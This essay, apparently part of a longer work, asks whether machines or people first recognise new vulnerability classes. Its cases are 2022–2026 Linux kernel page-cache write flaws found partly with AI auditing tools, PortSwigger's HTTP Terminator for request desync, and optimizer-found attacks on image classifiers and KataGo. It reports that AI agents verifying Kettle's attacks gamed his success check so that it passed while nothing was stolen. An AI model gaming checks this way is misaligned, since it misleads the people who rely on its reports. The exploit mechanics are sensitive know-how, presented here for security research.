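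The kernel stores flags for each piece of data in a pipe. One flag allows the kernel to add new data to the same page, so it must be off when the page belongs to a cached file. Code from 2016 did not set the flags for such pages, which was harmless until a 2020 change introduced this flag. After that, a value left over from the pipe's earlier use could allow the kernel to write into a file. The leftover value had been valid in that earlier use, which is probably why a detector for uninitialized memory did not report the bug.

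Kellermann reported the flaw on 20 February 2022 and published it on 7 March. No fuzzer or auditor had been searching for it. The checksums in the log files had served as the oracle by accident. The first fuzzing study also had an accidental origin, in line noise during a storm.

### Copy Fail

The security company Theori disclosed Copy Fail on 29 April 2026. It began with an idea from Taeyang Lee, a Theori researcher who had studied AF_ALG, the interface through which ordinary programs can use the kernel's encryption code. According to *Copy Fail* (Im, 2026), Lee realized that splice lets any user feed pages of cached files into that code. He suspected that the origin of such pages was an under-explored source of vulnerabilities.

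Other Theori researchers were already finding serious flaws in Android drivers and Apple's kernel with Xint Code, the company's AI tool for auditing source code. They ran it next on the Linux encryption code. Xint Code accepts an optional note from its operator. In three sentences, the operator identified the code, asked the tool to examine every path that system calls can reach, and pointed out that splice can deliver pages of read-only files to the encryption code's inputs. The scan took about an hour, and Copy Fail was its most severe finding.

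The flaw arose from changes made years apart:

1. In 2011, developers added a routine called authencesn for IPsec, a set of protocols for encrypted network traffic. It used the output buffer as scratch space. Only the kernel's own network code called the routine at the time, and this did no harm.
2. In 2015, AF_ALG gained support for this type of encryption, so splice could now deliver file pages as input. Developers also adapted authencesn to a new internal interface, and it began to write four scratch bytes past the end of its proper output. Input and output were still separate, so the file pages were safe.
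3. In 2017, an optimization attached the last part of the input to the end of the output. The four scratch bytes could now land in a cached file.

An attacker can choose the file, the position and the four bytes. Decryption then fails because the attacker's data is not genuinely encrypted, but the kernel never restores the original bytes.

Im describes each change as reasonable on its own. The false assumption was that every encryption routine would write only within its own output. No code enforced this and no documentation required it. InfoQ's *Copy Fail and Dirty Frag* suggests that the flaw survived because reviewers of this code mainly check whether the cryptography is correct, not where the memory came from.

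### How much the tool contributed

Lee's note identified where an attacker could get in and which data was worth protecting, but not authencesn, the scratch space or the 2017 optimization. Xint Code still had to find code that wrote to the pages and determine that a user could control the write, which nobody had done in almost nine years. That was a substantial contribution, but the task was much easier than searching the whole kernel without an initial suspicion.

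It is hard to tell how much easier Lee's observation made the search, because Im describes no scan without it. Running the tool on the old code several times with the observation and several times without it would give a rough estimate. The account also comes from the company that sells the tool, although it is fairly candid about the human contribution. copy.fail, the finders' page about the flaw, describes the discovery as AI-assisted and credits the starting insight to Lee. InfoQ's summary, which mentions a single prompt and no custom harness, is accurate but leaves out Lee's idea.

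A fuzzer that only detects crashes would have missed Copy Fail, because the kernel keeps running normally after the faulty write. A suitable oracle is the simple rule that a file's contents must stay the same while no program with permission to change the file is running. Someone could have written that rule after Dirty COW, a 2016 flaw with the same effect, without suspecting the encryption code. The fuzzer would still have had to assemble a valid request to authencesn with a file's pages in the right place.

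| Question | Copy Fail |
|---|---|
| Who met the first instance? | A person (Kellermann) if Dirty Pipe belongs to the class, otherwise a machine (Xint Code) |
| Who defined what counts as failure? | A person with this class in mind (Lee), though the tool judged the individual findings |
| Who chose where to search? | People who expected such flaws there |
| Who recognized that the instance was one of a class? | A person (Lee), who suspected the class before the search |

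Copy Fail fits the claim whichever way the first question is answered, because a person predicted the class and a machine then found an example. Rice (2026) states in *Copy Fail and Its Descendants*, an analysis for the security vendor VulnCheck, that AI wrote most of the original disclosure. If so, a model may also have helped to put the false assumption into words, but Lee's suspicion came first.

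### Dirty Frag

The fix for Copy Fail closed the route through AF_ALG by undoing the 2017 optimization. The scratch write in authencesn remained, and the kernel's network code provided another route to it.

Hyunwoo Kim found that route after Copy Fail prompted a search for similar flaws. Kim's *Dirty Frag* describes two. The first is in the code that decrypts IPsec packets. To save time, this code decrypts a packet in place, writing the result over the encrypted data. It should first make a private copy if the packet contains memory that belongs to something else, but a shortcut skipped the copy. A packet could therefore include pages of a cached file, and the authencesn scratch write would change them. The second flaw is in RxRPC, a protocol used mainly by a network file system, and does not involve authencesn. The RxRPC code decrypts eight bytes in place without checking whose memory they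 are in. Kim combined the two flaws because each works on some systems where the other does not.

Kim reported the IPsec flaw to the kernel's security team on 30 April, one day after Theori's announcement. Kuan-Ting Chen reported the same flaw nine hours later. The planned disclosure date was 12 May, but developers merged the fix into a public code repository on 7 May, and Brad Spengler, a Linux security developer, publicly described the flaw as "copyfail-class".

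A researcher who goes by SiCk saw this, read the fix and published a working attack the same day. In *Copy Fail 2 / Dirty Frag*, SiCk (2026) denies any contact with the people who were keeping the flaw secret. Kim then released the full details. Once Copy Fail had made the pattern familiar, several people could recognize another example of it, one of them from the fix alone.

It is unclear whether AI helped find Dirty Frag. Rice counts it among the flaws that people found with AI assistance, but Kim described it without mentioning any AI tool.

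### How the repair exposed Fragnesia

To fix the IPsec flaw, the kernel now marks a file's pages as shared when splice puts them into a packet, and the decryption code makes a private copy of any packet with that marker. This works only if the marker always stays with the pages.

The kernel could lose the marker for shared pages when it merged the contents of two network buffers, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-46300*, an entry in a public vulnerability database. The decryption code then treated those pages as private and wrote to them. William Bowling of the V12 security team found this flaw, called Fragnesia, with the help of an AI auditing tool. James (2026) relayed the team's disclosure on 13 May in *Linux kernel LPE ("fragnesia", copyfail 3.0)*.

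Help Net Security's *Fragnesia* quotes Kim as saying that the earlier patch had "accidentally activated" the flaw. Rice similarly describes an old fault in the merging code that the patch made exploitable.

The fix for Fragnesia was also incomplete. By 15 May the V12 team had described another variant, in which the kernel lost the marker when it split a buffer rather than when it merged two. *Unidentified Fragnesia Variant with Public PoC* notes that nobody had audited the splitting code after the first fix.

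Each place in the network code that handles the marker wrongly can produce another variant. The fix for Copy Fail was sturdier because it kept file pages out of the writable output, much as Weimer's bash patch kept outside text away from the parser. Doing the same throughout the network code would require more copying, which splice is designed to avoid.

### Whether PinTheft belongs

The V12 team published PinTheft on 19 May. Aaron Esau had found the bug with the team's AI tool, and other teams had found it independently. The bug is in RDS, a network protocol. Of the common Linux distributions V12 tested, only Arch Linux makes RDS available by default.

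James (2026) reproduces the team's explanation in *PinTheft Linux LPE*. The kernel counts how many of its parts are using each page of memory, and frees the page when the count reaches zero. If a certain RDS operation fails halfway, the kernel releases its reference to a page twice, which lowers the count by one too many. An attacker can repeat this until the kernel frees a page that another part still uses. If the kernel then assigns the page to a cached file, the part with the outdated reference can write to that file.

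PinTheft has the same result as Copy Fail, but its cause is a counting error that leads to a use of freed memory, one of the oldest classes of flaw. Stanescu (2026), in *PinTheft Linux kernel vulnerability mitigation*, written for the company behind Ubuntu, calls it a reference count bug and compares it with Copy Fail only for its effect. Rice attributes all five 2026 flaws to the kernel modifying data in place without checking whether the page belongs to a cached file. That explanation fits PinTheft badly, because the outdated reference was legitimate when the kernel created it and the page did not yet belong to a file.

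| Flaw | Public disclosure | Finder | Known part of AI | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dirty Pipe | 7 March 2022 | Kellermann | None in his account | A leftover flag permits a write to a file's page |
| Copy Fail | 29 April 2026 | Lee and colleagues at Theori | Xint Code found the flaw from Lee's idea | A scratch write lands in a file's page |
| Dirty Frag (two flaws) | 7 May 2026 | Kim, and Chen independently for the IPsec flaw | Unclear | Network code decrypts in place on a file's pages |
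| Fragnesia | 13 May 2026 | Bowling | An AI auditing tool helped | The kernel loses the marker that protects shared pages |
| PinTheft | 19 May 2026 | Esau, and other teams independently | The V12 tool | The kernel gives up a page twice |

### When the class began

If the class consists of all flaws that let a user change the cached copy of a read-only file, it goes back at least to Dirty COW in 2016 and includes PinTheft. But this definition groups flaws only by the harm they do. Dirty COW came from a timing error, Dirty Pipe from a leftover flag and PinTheft from a miscount, so finding more of each requires a different search.

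Tok (2026), in *Another Universal Linux Local Privilege Escalation (LPE) Vulnerability*, defines the class more usefully by its cause, which is that the kernel works in place on pages of cached files without checking that it has exclusive access to them. This definition suggests tracing each page that splice can deliver and checking whether any code writes to it. Copy Fail, Dirty Frag and Fragnesia clearly belong to this class, and PinTheft does not.

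Dirty Pipe is a borderline case because the kernel did check whether it could write to the page, but relied on a leftover flag. Theori places Dirty Pipe in the "same family" as Copy Fail but with a different mechanism, while Kim puts both in one class. Including it seems right because in both cases code wrote to a page that splice had passed to it only for reading. With Dirty Pipe included, the first known instance dates from 2022.

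Kellermann's patch set the forgotten flags, and he compared the flaw with Dirty COW because of its effect. Some kernel developers evidently understood the danger in their own area, since the IPsec code already had a way to make private copies before decrypting. In 2026, Lee treated the origin of pages as a general search target. The class was thus recognized about four years after its first instance, compared with about ten years for format strings.

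### The wider yield of 2026

AI tools also greatly increased the number of reported kernel flaws. TechSpot (2026) describes a graph by Greg Kroah-Hartman, one of the kernel's leading maintainers, of the CVEs fixed in each release. The count averaged about 500 for versions 6.9 to 6.19, rose to about 1,000 from version 7.0, and passed 1,500 with version 7.2. TechSpot also gives a figure of nearly 2,000 per release, apparently a projection for version 7.3.

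According to TechSpot, AI systems found most of the recent bugs, but the vast majority of the CVEs are low-priority or affect obsolete parts of the kernel. Reports to the maintainers rose from two or three a week in 2024 to between five and ten a day in 2026. In May, Linus Torvalds complained that the private security mailing list had become almost unmanageable.

One tool that finds such bugs is VEGA, which uses a language model to audit kernel code. In *[RFC] VEGA* (2026), its developer Yuan Tan reported in July that it had found hundreds of valid bugs since February. This is Tan's own count. Tan also reported that a team including student volunteers had worked on fixes for more than 100 confirmed bugs. The team could not handle the rest, so Tan proposed a public list modelled on the one syzbot keeps for bugs found by syzkaller.

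Each public VEGA report would contain a crash log and a small program that reproduces the bug. This makes reports easier for maintainers to check, but it brings back part of a fuzzer's limitation, the reliance on crashes. A flaw like Copy Fail, which does not crash the kernel, would not fit the format even if the model had found it by reading the code.

### What is known about the classes

Neither Kroah-Hartman's graph nor Tan's announcement sorts the bugs by cause. The figures cited earlier from the vendor Securin, in which memory corruption accounts for most AI-discovered flaws, come from only 186 CVEs. Securin gives the share as 50.1% in one place and 57.7% in another. Both are higher than the share among other CVEs, but the exact numbers are unreliable.

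Even if Securin had looked for new classes, a sample of 186 flaws would have been too small to settle the question. If one flaw in a thousand belongs to a new class, as assumed earlier, there is about an 83% chance that a sample of that size contains none.

Searches without a human hint like Lee's are more informative, and Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic ran one. InfoQ reports that he used a simple script to run Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, on every source file in the kernel. The search found five vulnerabilities, including a heap buffer overflow in the code for network file systems that was exploitable from another machine. People had missed this flaw for 23 years, but it was not a new kind of failure, because heap buffer overflows are a much older class.

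### Duplicate reports

Separate finders often reported the same flaw, as Kim and Chen did with Dirty Frag and several teams did with PinTheft. Such duplicates can help to estimate how many flaws remain. Suppose one team finds *a* flaws, another finds *b*, and *m* of them are the same. If the two teams search independently and every flaw is equally easy to find, then

total number of findable flaws ≈ *a* × *b* / *m*.

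For example, if the first team finds 100 flaws, the second finds 80, and 20 flaws are on both lists, then the first team has found a quarter of the second team's flaws. It has probably found about a quarter of all the flaws too, which would make the total about 400.

The searches that followed Copy Fail were far from independent, because everyone had just read the same announcement and was looking for the same mistake in similar code. Teams that use similar language models may also tend to notice the same flaws. Both effects increase the overlap and make the estimated total too low. Frequent duplicates may only mean that everyone searched the same places after a new class was recognized, so they do not show that the kernel is running out of flaws.

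None of the kernel flaws described here clearly belongs to a new class that a language model recognized on its own. This finding does not cover discoveries by Big Sleep, Google's AI agent for finding vulnerabilities, or by Anthropic's Mythos models, which would need to be assessed with the same four questions. The HTTP Terminator, an automated system that proposed new web attack techniques in 2026, is a more direct test of whether a system can recognize a new class, because proposing a technique requires some idea of the assumption it breaks.

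## 2026: An automated system that proposed new web attack techniques

James Kettle, director of research at the security company PortSwigger, built the HTTP Terminator to find out whether an autonomous system can invent attack techniques. He presented it at the Black Hat conference in August 2026 and described it in *Can AI do novel security research?* (Kettle, 2026). Most of its discoveries were new ways to carry out known attacks. But a language model in the system also generated a description of a general mistake in web servers, which Kettle counts among the project's most significant discoveries. This is the closest any case so far has come to a machine recognizing a failure class.

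### Requests that run together

The attack is called request desynchronization, or request smuggling. Many websites have a front-end server that receives all users' requests and passes them to a back-end server over a shared connection. In HTTP/1.1, an older version of the web's main protocol, each server determines separately where one request ends and the next begins. If the front-end treats the body of a request as 400 bytes long and the back-end treats it as 256, the back-end reads the last 144 bytes as the start of the next request, which may come from another user. An attacker can use this to alter other users' requests, and sometimes to receive their responses, including account credentials. A request that causes this mismatch is called a trigger.

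This class was already known. According to PortSwigger (2025), it became prominent with the company's own work in 2019, and Kettle had researched it for four years. According to PortSwigger's *Can AI Do Novel Research?* (2026), he chose the topic because he would notice if the system presented a published technique as its own.

### A forerunner from 2016

Kettle had tried to automate the search for unknown classes in 2016. Web scanners of the time sent a fixed list of attacks and looked for known signs of success. His scanner, presented in *Backslash Powered Scanning*, sends pairs of similar inputs and compares the website's responses. One input might contain a quotation mark, and the other the same mark after a backslash, which tells many programming languages to treat it as ordinary text. If only the bare mark changes the response, the website may be interpreting the visitor's text as code.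 The scanner labels an input "vulnerable" if it can identify the flaw, and "interesting" if the responses differ for reasons it can't identify, which a person then has to investigate.

Kettle argues that this scanner could have found server-side template injection before anyone knew of that class of vulnerability. The vulnerability occurs when a website puts a visitor's text into a page template and runs it as part of the template, much as the C shell used outside text as a format string. His argument is plausible, but he made it with hindsight. He designed the scanner's most general probe by simplifying a template injection attack, and one of the input pairs tests template syntax.

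An incident from Kettle's research on template injection is better evidence. Before he had published anything about the class, a client complained that PortSwigger's toolkit, Burp Suite, had wrongly reported cross-site scripting on the client's website. Kettle checked and found template injection. An ordinary scanner had flagged an instance of a class that was not yet public, but had labeled it cross-site scripting.

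### Ideas from technical standards

For the HTTP Terminator, Kettle first asked a language model for new requests that would expose bugs in how web servers handle connections. He avoided the words "desync" and "smuggling", but many of the answers still seemed to come from his own publications. The best answers were also already known, though obscure enough to look new to someone unfamiliar with the field.

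His solution was to give the model tiny pieces of text that were not about attacks. The system split 138 specifications for web and email protocols into 15,000 fragments of one to three sentences. For each fragment, it asked the model for one to five triggers that used it. About 30,000 candidates were left after the system removed duplicates.

The system tested them on 30,000 websites whose owners permit such testing through bug bounty or vulnerability disclosure programmes, and found about 700 (2.3%) vulnerable. To avoid overloading any site, it sent each one less than one request a second. It can also combine triggers, and Kettle writes that it would eventually try more than a billion combinations on each site. At less than one request a second, that would take over 30 years, so the search covered only a tiny share of them.

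The most productive trigger came from a sentence about a content type, a label that tells the recipient what a message contains. This particular label has a special meaning in responses. The model put it in a request with an elaborate body, which failed on every site. But a simpler request with the same label worked on more than 200 sites, which ran several kinds of server software. Kettle writes that he would never have paid much attention to the sentence, because it was about responses and he had never seen this kind of label cause a desync.

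The model had therefore proposed an idea that a leading expert would have passed over. The idea was still a variant, because it was a new trigger for a known failure class.

### A rule that compares responses

To decide whether a candidate works, the system applies a simple test:

1. It sends an ordinary request and checks that the site responds to it consistently.
2. It sends the candidate over one connection to the site and the ordinary request over another.
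3. If the response to the ordinary request changes, it records a possible desync.

The system sends the two requests over separate connections because one visitor's request should never affect another's response. It tries known forms of the attack only after a response changes, to see whether the flaw belongs to a familiar type.

The oracle does not specify what the changed response should look like, so it can detect kinds of desync that Kettle had not foreseen. Revizor's oracle for processors has the same advantage. However, Kettle's oracle is still specific to the broad class of desync attacks, because it checks the assumption they break, that requests do not affect each other. It would miss a flaw that changed only the response to the attacker's own request.

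A bug in Kettle's test software garbled one of the candidates, and the garbled request made an investment website leak part of its memory. The leak happened to change the response's status code, so the system flagged it as a desync. Kettle concluded that the system was probably causing other dangerous behaviour without flagging it, so he added a detector for strange-looking responses.

Another bug in the software corrupted every request of one type, so the system recorded failures for triggers that would have worked. Kettle noticed the bug only after two collaborators had used such a trigger to exploit a login server and he wondered why his system had not found it. Once he fixed the bug, a trigger that the system had invented months earlier worked on most of one bank's public infrastructure, so the system's earlier failure to find this flaw was not evidence that the bank was secure.

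Kettle also used AI agents to show that the flaws could do harm. The agents often mistook normal server behaviour for a successful attack, so he used ordinary code to check their claims. At first, the agents found ways around the check. For example, they described the victim's response in terms that also matched the response to the attack, so the check passed even though they had stolen nothing. Kettle closed these gaps and reports that the final version produced no false positives.

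### The rediscovery test

Before building the full system, Kettle tested whether models could reinvent a technique he had developed but never published. The technique detects whether a front-end server changes a request before passing it on. Most servers reject headers, the labelled lines at the start of a request, if they are too long. A tester can therefore use the back-end's limit to measure whether the front-end has changed the length of the headers.

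In his example, the back-end accepted a header value of 64,040 ordinary characters and rejected anything longer. When he replaced two of the characters with an unusual two-byte sequence, the limit fell to 64,030, so the front-end must have expanded the sequence by ten bytes.

| Models | What Kettle asked | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| The best from OpenAI and Anthropic at the time | How to detect that a front-end server changes its input | 0% |
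| The same | A narrower question about one kind of text, with an easy but often unavailable solution ruled out | 5% |
| The same | The question with a related technique added as inspiration | 0% |
| Newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol | The question with the related technique | 30% |

The related technique was one of Kettle's own, and it had led him to the ruler. It compares a server's response times for a domain name of the maximum permitted length and for one that is a character too long. Kettle wanted the models to pick up the idea of using a length limit, but the older ones consistently focused on the timing.

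The example drew the models towards its most obvious feature and away from the more general idea behind it, an effect called anchoring. Fuzzers that start from templates of known attacks have a similar problem. PentesterLab's *AI as a research partner, not a replacement* (2026) also highlights the finding that extra context can make a model less creative.

The percentages are weaker evidence than Kettle's description of the answers, because he does not give the number of attempts. If he asked each question 20 times, a model with a true success rate of 5% would have about a 36% chance of failing every time (0.95²⁰). With 100 attempts, that chance would be less than 1%. The rise to 30% is harder to explain by chance, but Kettle does not report how often the newer models succeed without the related technique, so they may be better at using inspiration or just better at the problem.

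The test was also easier than discovering something unaided, because Kettle knew that an answer existed and which easy answer to exclude. The ruler is a way to measure a server rather than a new class of failure.

Even so, a 5% success rate can be enough for an automated system. If attempts are independent, 60 of them have a 95% chance of producing at least one success. The system also needs an easy and reliable way to tell successes from failures. Kettle had one for desync triggers.

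Anchoring matters less when the aim is to find variants. In *Testing AI for Vulnerability Research*, the security researcher xclow3n describes giving a model 149 known attack techniques and an analysis of 100 earlier flaws in software for SAML, a standard for logging in to many services with one account. The model found 14 confirmed vulnerabilities in 20 minutes in one little-examined SAML library. When the same approach was used on a mature library, only one of 18 findings was worth reporting.

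### Shared-Parser Confusion

The last stage of the HTTP Terminator, which Kettle calls the cascade, used each discovery as a source of new ideas. The system gave a language model the evidence for a working trigger and the fragment that had inspired it. It then prompted the model to suggest one to three explanations for the server's behaviour, consider whether any of them had wider security implications, and extrapolate beyond desync attacks.

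Kettle found that the model made useful small connections but struggled with broader ones that he could see himself. A second prompt telling the model that it was not thinking big enough helped a little.

One finding the model analysed involved the content type that had worked on more than 200 sites. The model wrote that the relevant rule was meant for responses, and that a server using the same code to read requests and responses would wrongly apply the rule to requests. In some runs it concluded more broadly that "any response-processing feature could be exploited by a request".

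Kettle named this Shared-Parser Confusion. The false assumption is that code for handling responses will only receive responses. This is specific enough to meet the rule for classes set out earlier, because a tester can put each response-only feature into a request and see whether the server acts on it, and a developer can make the code check which kind of message it is reading.

Kettle recognized that the idea applied well beyond desync attacks. It also explained his earlier observation that some servers act on a Set-Cookie header in a request, although only responses should contain one. When he then looked for earlier work on the idea, the closest he found was by the security researcher Orange Tsai, who had attacked the Apache web server through the Location header, which normally belongs in a response and redirects the browser. Kettle considers the overlap partial because Tsai concentrated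 on Apache and did not turn the idea into a class that covers other servers.

If Tsai's attack belongs to the class, a person found the first instance, but the model still seems to have produced the general statement. Miller and colleagues did not generalize from the C shell crash in this way.

It is harder to say how much of the recognition the machine did. The model made the broadest connection only intermittently, and Kettle does not say how many worthless ideas he had to read. If a system produces hundreds of general statements and an expert picks out the one that is true and important, the expert has done much of the recognizing. Kettle writes that the discovery was not fully autonomous and that neither he nor the system would have made it alone.

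Shared-Parser Confusion also needs more examples. PortSwigger's summary calls it "a genuinely new class of vulnerability", and the paper also calls it an attack concept that will probably lead to many notable attacks in the coming years. But the main demonstrated attack relies on one content type. If researchers find no other response features they can exploit this way, Shared-Parser Confusion will look more like a good explanation of one trigger and Tsai's earlier attack than a new class.

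The same prompts led to two other ideas that Kettle thinks deserve further research. In one, a server copies text from a request into the first line of its response. In the other, a cache might store part of a page as if it were the whole page. He saw servers behave in ways that could make these attacks possible, but he has not shown that either does real harm.

### Response forking

Kettle reached another possible class, response forking, in a more familiar way. The detector he had added after the memory leak looked for responses that mixed text and binary data. It flagged a site where a block of unreadable data followed the normal response. Kettle investigated by hand and found that the server had answered one request twice, and that the block was the second, different response in compressed form.

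Unlike an ordinary desync, response forking does not depend on two servers disagreeing about the length of a request, and the request does not even need a body. In theory, the extra response could still mismatch a site's responses and requests, so that visitors receive pages meant for other people. This did not happen on the site where Kettle found response forking, and nobody appears to have exploited it anywhere else.

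Kettle then extended the detector to look for a second page or stray headers inside a response. The extended detector found a previously unknown flaw in Apache Traffic Server, now CVE-2026-63078, but no other case of response forking. The discovery was partly luck, because the model had not followed its instructions and had written a request for a different kind of attack.

| Question | Shared-Parser Confusion | Response forking |
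|---|---|---|
| Who met the first instance? | A person (Tsai) if the Apache attack counts, otherwise a machine | A machine |
| Who defined what counts as failure? | A person, with a rule for desync in general | A person who was looking for memory leaks |
| Who chose where to search? | A person who expected desync flaws, but not this cause | A person who expected desync flaws |
| Who recognized that the instance was one of a class? | A language model stated the class, and a person picked it out and validated it | A person |

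Shared-Parser Confusion is the strongest partial counterexample so far, because a machine did at least part of the work of recognizing the class. It is only partial because there was a precedent from Tsai and Kettle had a role in selecting the idea. Response forking resembles the C shell crash, except that the person who read the machine's output saw at once that it might be a new class. Only one case is known, so it is too early to say whether it is one.

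### One expert and one company

Kettle worked in his own field, which makes his judgement of what is new more credible but limits what his results show about other fields. He knew how to break the problem into steps and which strange results to follow up. Someone with less experience might have accepted the old techniques that the model first presented as new.

Desync attacks also suit automation unusually well, because a program can test each idea on a real website within seconds. Kettle advises researchers who want to avoid competing with AI to choose topics where automatic evaluation is extremely difficult, which implies that the method should work much less well there.

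PortSwigger has a commercial interest in the results. Gray's *James Kettle built an AI hacker* (2026), a sponsored interview published in May, discussed how the research would feed into Burp Suite. Help Net Security's *PortSwigger introduces Burp AT for agentic AI security testing* (2026) reports that the company announced an AI product for professional testers on 30 July, shortly before Kettle's talk. Kettle writes that the HTTP Terminator is not part of the new product, but that lessons from it influenced the design. His conclusion that AI research systems achieve most with an expert involved suits a company that sells tools to experts.

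Outsiders have confirmed some of the flaws. Apache's developers patched theirs, and one bank traced its problem to a misconfigured Citrix product. This shows that the attacks worked, but not that the techniques were new. *Can AI invent new attack techniques?* (Hughes, 2026) announced on 12 August that PortSwigger had released the source code, so other researchers can try the method.

No independent replication seems to have appeared yet, and the published reactions are mostly commentary. PentesterLab calls the HTTP research good but considers the method the bigger lesson. Risky Business' *James Kettle on inventing new attack techniques with LLMs* (2026) stresses that the system produced triggers Kettle had not thought of, but warns against expecting such results from a single prompt.

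The closest independent comparison is an earlier experiment by xclow3n, who used AI to find gaps and contradictions in HTTP specifications and tested the resulting requests on 23 servers. One server read the length 400 as a base-8 number, which is 256, as in the example above. Of the 55 findings, xclow3n confirmed eight as exploitable desync flaws or similar attacks. The AI found the servers' mistakes, but xclow3n worked out every combination of servers that made an attack possible. The AI also exaggerated many of its findings, so xclow3n had to check each one in a lab.

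Both experiments therefore suggest that models can find promising oddities in technical standards. Kettle's system got further on its own, probably in large part because he had built better checks. Neither experiment supports leaving the final judgement to the model.

Other work from 2026 shows models combining or extending ideas that people supplied. TechRadar's *OpenAI's Codex helps discover HTTP/2 Bomb DoS attack* reports that researchers at the security company Calif used an AI agent to find a way to overload web servers. The attack makes a server reserve a lot of memory for very little data, then keeps the connection open so that the server cannot release the memory. People already knew both methods, so the combination is a new technique but hardly a new class. According to PentesterLab, researchers at another company, elttam, found models much more useful once a person had chosen a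 promising direction. Theori's tool also found Copy Fail after a person had chosen the direction.

### Who found the top techniques of 2025

PortSwigger's annual list of the best web security research gives a rough indication of how common machine discoveries were before the HTTP Terminator. For *Top 10 web hacking techniques of 2025*, the security community nominated 63 pieces of research and voted for 15 finalists. A panel of five experts, including Kettle, then chose the top ten, and Kettle excluded his own work.

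The list credits only people for its ten entries. Many of the entries develop older ideas. The winner, Vladislav Korchagin, adapted database attack methods to template injection, the class from Kettle's 2016 argument. The runner-up, Alex Brown, turned a narrow way of extracting data from certain web frameworks into a general method. Takeshi Kaneko's sixth-place entry began as an unintended solution in a hacking competition.

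Ten entries are too few to rule out that machines contributed substantially. If machines had made a quarter of all such discoveries, a random list of ten would contain none of theirs about 6% of the time (0.75¹⁰). The list also names only the people who published the research, so a scanner or a language model could have produced the first odd result behind any of these techniques without being credited, just as Burp Suite had flagged template injection under the wrong name.

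## 2013 to 2025: Failures of trained systems that optimization found first

The strongest candidate counterexamples to the claim come from machine learning. Since 2013, researchers have used optimizers to search for inputs or opponents that make a trained system fail. An optimizer changes the input or opponent step by step and keeps the changes that bring it closer to a numerical goal, so it can reach failures that random testing would almost never hit. Some of these searches produced the first known example of a failure class, and people worked out afterwards what the class was.

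### Adversarial examples

An image classifier is a neural network that turns a picture's pixel values into a label. Researchers had assumed that such a network gives nearly identical pictures the same label, because a change too small to see does not alter what a picture shows. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) used an optimizer to test this assumption.

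Let *x* be a picture with pixel values between 0 and 1, *f*(*x*) the label the network gives it, and *l* some wrong label. They looked for the smallest change *r* for which

*f*(*x* + *r*) = *l*,

with every pixel still between 0 and 1. Solving this exactly is hard, so they used a standard optimization method to minimize

*c*|*r*| + loss(*x* + *r*, *l*).

One term penalizes big changes, and the other penalizes any label except *l*, because the loss is large when the network considers *l* unlikely. The researchers varied the constant *c*, which sets the balance between the two terms, to find a small change that still produced the wrong label.

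An optimizer can always find some change to a picture that makes a classifier label it "ostrich", because it could in principle turn the whole picture into an ostrich. Surprisingly, for every network and every picture they tried, the researchers found a change that people could hardly see. In one set of pictures, AlexNet, a leading classifier of the time, labelled all the altered versions "ostrich". The average change was about 0.7% of the range from black to white.

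Random noise reduces a network's accuracy far less than optimized changes do. On handwritten digits, optimized changes of typical size 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero. Random noise about sixteen times as large made the digits hardly readable, but the network still labeled about half of them correctly. A fuzzer that added random noise to pictures would therefore have missed these failures, now known as adversarial examples.

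*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) points out that linear classifiers have the same problem, and it is easier to see in them why random noise does so little. A linear classifier multiplies each of *n* pixels by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose all the weights have the same size *w*. Changing every pixel by ε in whichever direction raises the total adds *n*ε*w*. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out, and typically shift the total by only about √*n* ε*w*. For a 28 × 28 image of a digit, which has 784 pixels, the chosen changes have 28 times the effect of random ones, and this ratio is higher for larger images.

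Szegedy and colleagues also split their training digits into two halves and trained separate networks on them. Changes designed to fool one network, enlarged to a typical size of 0.1, made a network trained on the other half mislabel 43% of the digits, compared with 2.7% for random noise of that size. This showed that the flaw was not specific to one network or one set of training pictures.

### Spam filters and the question of novelty

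People had been fooling classifiers for years before 2013. Spammers, for example, got past filters by misspelling telltale words or adding harmless ones. In *Wild Patterns*, Biggio and Roli (2017) begin their history of the field with this kind of work on simpler algorithms and stress its connections with later work on deep networks.

Adversarial examples and spam that evades filters exploit different false assumptions. A spam filter relies on words that the sender can choose, while the assumption that failed in 2013 was that inputs very close to a correctly labelled one get the same label. If the class is defined more broadly as "an attacker alters an input to get the wrong label", then people found the first instance and adversarial examples are a variant.

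That narrower description suggests specific remedies, so it meets the earlier rule for classes. Szegedy and colleagues proposed training on the altered pictures and limiting how much each layer of a network can magnify a change. They calculated an upper limit on that magnification for each of AlexNet's eight main layers, and multiplying these gives a combined limit of about 790,000. A low enough combined limit would rule out adversarial examples, but a high one does not prove that they exist.

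On the narrower definition, a machine produced the first instance. However, the researchers had already defined most of the class when they set the search goal, which was a small change that produces a wrong label. They did not expect the changes to be so small, but they knew what a violation would look like, much as Revizor's developers did when they wrote a contract for processors. Adversarial examples are therefore only a partial counterexample, despite their fame.

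Adversarial examples are still not fully explained. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026), a theoretical paper, credits Szegedy and colleagues with first observing them empirically and lists several later attempts to explain them.

### An opponent trained to beat KataGo

In Go, two players place stones on a grid, usually 19 by 19. A player captures a connected group of the opponent's stones by filling every empty point next to it. KataGo was the strongest publicly available Go program in 2022. It had learned mainly by playing against itself and was far better than any human.

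In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an adversary program solely to beat KataGo. The adversary could query KataGo's network about any position but had no access to its weights. It started with random weights and played against fixed copies of KataGo, first early, weak versions and then stronger ones that looked further ahead. It learned only from its own moves.

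The first adversary exploited the scoring rules. A game ends when both players pass, and under the computer rules KataGo used, a player gets no points for territory that still contains enemy stones. The adversary left stones scattered through KataGo's territory, and KataGo passed while it was losing under those rules. The adversary won 99.9% of games this way when KataGo played without looking ahead. The researchers then restricted when KataGo could pass, and the adversary lost every game.

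The researchers repeated the search against the patched program and found a quite different attack. The adversary sets up a small group of stones and lets KataGo surround it with a ring of stones, then surrounds the ring from outside. A beginner could often save the ring with an obvious move, but KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% until just before the capture.

This "cyclic" attack won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the original KataGo at 4,096 visits per move. Visits measure how much a program looks ahead, and 4,096 is well above what KataGo needs to beat the best humans. At ten million visits, which can take over an hour per move, the adversary still won 72% of 50 games. Training the adversary took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. It still played at a beginner's level in over 2,300 games on a public server.

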